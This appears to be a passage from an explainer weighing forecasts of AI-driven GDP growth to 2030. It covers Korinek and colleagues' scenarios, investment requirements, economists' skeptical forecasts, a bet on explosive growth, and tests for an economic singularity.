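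Korinek and colleagues assume the inputs for 2030 and attach no probabilities to them. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expect from AI. The model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6% when it uses these answers as inputs. This is close to the substantial scenario, though the middle half of the answers produce gains ranging from 3% to 19%.

Research plays almost no part in these results. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI. A richer economy spends more on research, but the benefits take decades to build up. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario, but the model already includes any self-improvement in its assumed productivity gains. So the 15% is a growth rate for one year during a rapid change in the level of output, and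 it does not show that AI has raised the growth limit.

The paper comes from Anthropic's research institute. Korinek is the company's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), and McCrory is an Anthropic economist, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The 14% figure for work that AI can affect comes from records of how people use Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic benefits if investors expect large effects from AI. The paper says its views are its authors' own, and in one of its scenarios AI matters very little.

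### How much investment fast growth needs

In the default simulation of GATE, a model developed by the research group Epoch AI, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to do roughly 50–70% of them.

Growth this fast is possible even when tasks are weak links, as they are in GATE, and the formula for the ceiling on output shows how. If machines take over 30% of people's tasks and do them extremely well, the same workers can concentrate on the other 70%. At σ = 0.5, output can then double. If the change takes less than four years, growth averages more than 20% over that period.

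Machines can do those tasks only if somebody builds them. Suppose each unit of capital yields 0.4 units of output a year and 5% of capital wears out, as in the earlier examples. For capital to grow by 20% a year, people would have to invest 62.5% of output. If machines are cheap enough that a unit of capital yields one unit of output a year, investing 25% is enough. In GATE, a planner who knows what AI will later be able to do chooses how much to invest, and so spends heavily on chips before the gains arrive. Real investors don't know how well AI will work and may not be able to keep the profits from it.

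The same problem affects the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. They assume that capital increases by 3% for each 1% rise in its rental price, which makes GDP 32% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. If capital increases by only 1%, GDP is 21% higher. If investors supply any amount of capital at the normal return, GDP is 43% higher.

Even in the middle case, capital ends up 56% above its path without AI. Building that much between mid-2026 and 2030 would take roughly three-quarters of everything the economy produced in those years, compared with about a quarter normally. Foreign investors could pay for some of it, and falling chip prices would make it cheaper. But the model has only one kind of capital and doesn't account for where the savings come from. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at past rates would provide,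 so growth of 15% by 2030 seems harder to reach than their assumptions about AI alone suggest.

### The case against growth above 10%

Most economists expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth. Experts expected around 4% if AI came to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks. They disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve.

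In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving very rapidly, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They are responding to people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could bring growth of 10–15% a year.

Moll and Imas first suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year makes people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas think most people who start from the level of income would choose a much lower growth rate.

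This argument works well against a forecast of constant double-digit growth, but less well against one of accelerating growth. If growth rises steadily from 2% to 10% over 15 years, people end up about 2.4 times as rich, not far above the doubling that fits Moll and Imas's baseline.

The second step accepts that explosive growth is possible in theory, even in a modified Solow model. Moll and Imas then argue that double-digit growth in practice requires five things to hold at once:

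- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending a lot on what AI automates.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The second condition covers messy jobs that are hard to automate, scarce physical inputs, and relational goods, which people value partly because a human provides them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas argued that such human services will stay scarce when much else does not. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that they could ever make up a large part of the economy. If everything machines make grows by 30% a year and human services don't grow at all, human services would have to take more than two-thirds of spending to keep total growth below 10%.

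Owners of capital could meet part of the third condition themselves by spending their extra income on more machines, which also counts as demand. In the extreme scenario, income from capital in 2030 is 81% higher than it would have been without AI, while workers' total income is about the same. But owners would buy more machines only if they expected to sell what those machines would make.

The fifth condition isn't necessary. Korinek and colleagues get growth of 15% with hardly any contribution from research and without robots taking over physical work. Fully automating production can also produce growth above 30% with no improvement in technology, provided the machines are cheap. So growth could still reach double digits if one condition failed. Moll and Imas have a stronger case for the first three conditions, because output can't grow that quickly without fast automation, spending and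 investment.

Optimists such as Bayesian Investor disagree mainly about the first condition, because they expect automation to come sooner. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two other optimists bet $60,000 on explosive growth against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At these odds, his side breaks even on average if the probability of that is 20%. The bet tests a narrower claim than the article makes, since Moll would still win if growth first passed 10% in 2036.

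### Tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs that should appear in economic statistics before growth explodes. In Nordhaus's model, the result depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. If they can do so easily, then as computing gets cheaper:

- productivity growth rises
- capital's share of income rises towards 100%
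- capital grows faster than output
- information technology becomes a larger part of the capital stock, and information a larger part of what people buy.

Nordhaus found that most of the evidence did not fit an approaching singularity. Capital's share of income had been rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be at least a century away.

Capital's share has not changed much since. Korinek and colleagues use the conventional 40% for the American economy, and Jones and Tonetti put it at 42% for American business in 2023. Labour's share fell by a little over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980, or about a tenth of a point a year. In the extreme scenario, capital's share would reach 55% by 2030, a rise of some 15 points in less than four years, large enough to be obvious without a statistical test. In the modest scenario, it would rise by only 0.6 points, too little to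 distinguish from ordinary variation.

A steady capital share is only weak evidence against a later growth explosion, because weak links can keep the share down even as machines take over most tasks. The share is most informative if it rises sharply.

Productivity statistics also show little effect from AI so far. Bank of America's economists put AI's current effect on the economy at 0.1%, according to Fortune (2026), though they expect the eventual productivity boom to be ten times as large. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026, below the 2.1% forecasters had expected, though one quarter is little evidence of a trend. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026), Korinek says AI is not yet visible in figures for growth, productivity or unemployment, and adds that productivity in cognitive work is hard to measure.

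### Spending on data centres

Only investment has changed dramatically. Korinek puts the growth of AI investment at 2.5-fold a year for two years. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and that forecasts had this roughly doubling in 2026. The forecast increase alone would be more than 1% of American GDP.

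Building data centres raises GDP even if nobody ever uses them productively, because GDP counts investment as output. If these companies spend an extra $380 billion in a year and half of it pays for imported equipment, the direct contribution to American growth is about 0.6 percentage points. Spending adds to growth only when it rises, so if it stays at that level the next year, the contribution is zero.

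Once the data centres are running, they also add to the capital stock. If companies spend $760 billion in a year, all of it on American data centres, the US capital stock grows by about 1%. With α at 0.4, that raises output by around 0.4%, but the gain disappears as the chips wear out unless companies replace them. In growth accounting, this gain counts as a contribution from capital, not as TFP growth.

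Wachter and Wachter ask what productivity gains companies must expect for their AI spending to make sense. On their calculations, AI would grow from about 3% of GDP to 8% by 2030, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. The companies know more about their own technology than outsiders do, so their spending is some evidence of what is coming. But they may also build too much, as railway and telecommunications companies have done before, either by mistake or because each wants to be first.

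Current data can't distinguish between the three scenarios for 2030, because all three start from the same mid-2026 data and differ almost entirely after 2027. The earliest evidence would probably come from the share of work that the average business gives to AI. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of all work rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% at the start of 2030, more than doubling every year.
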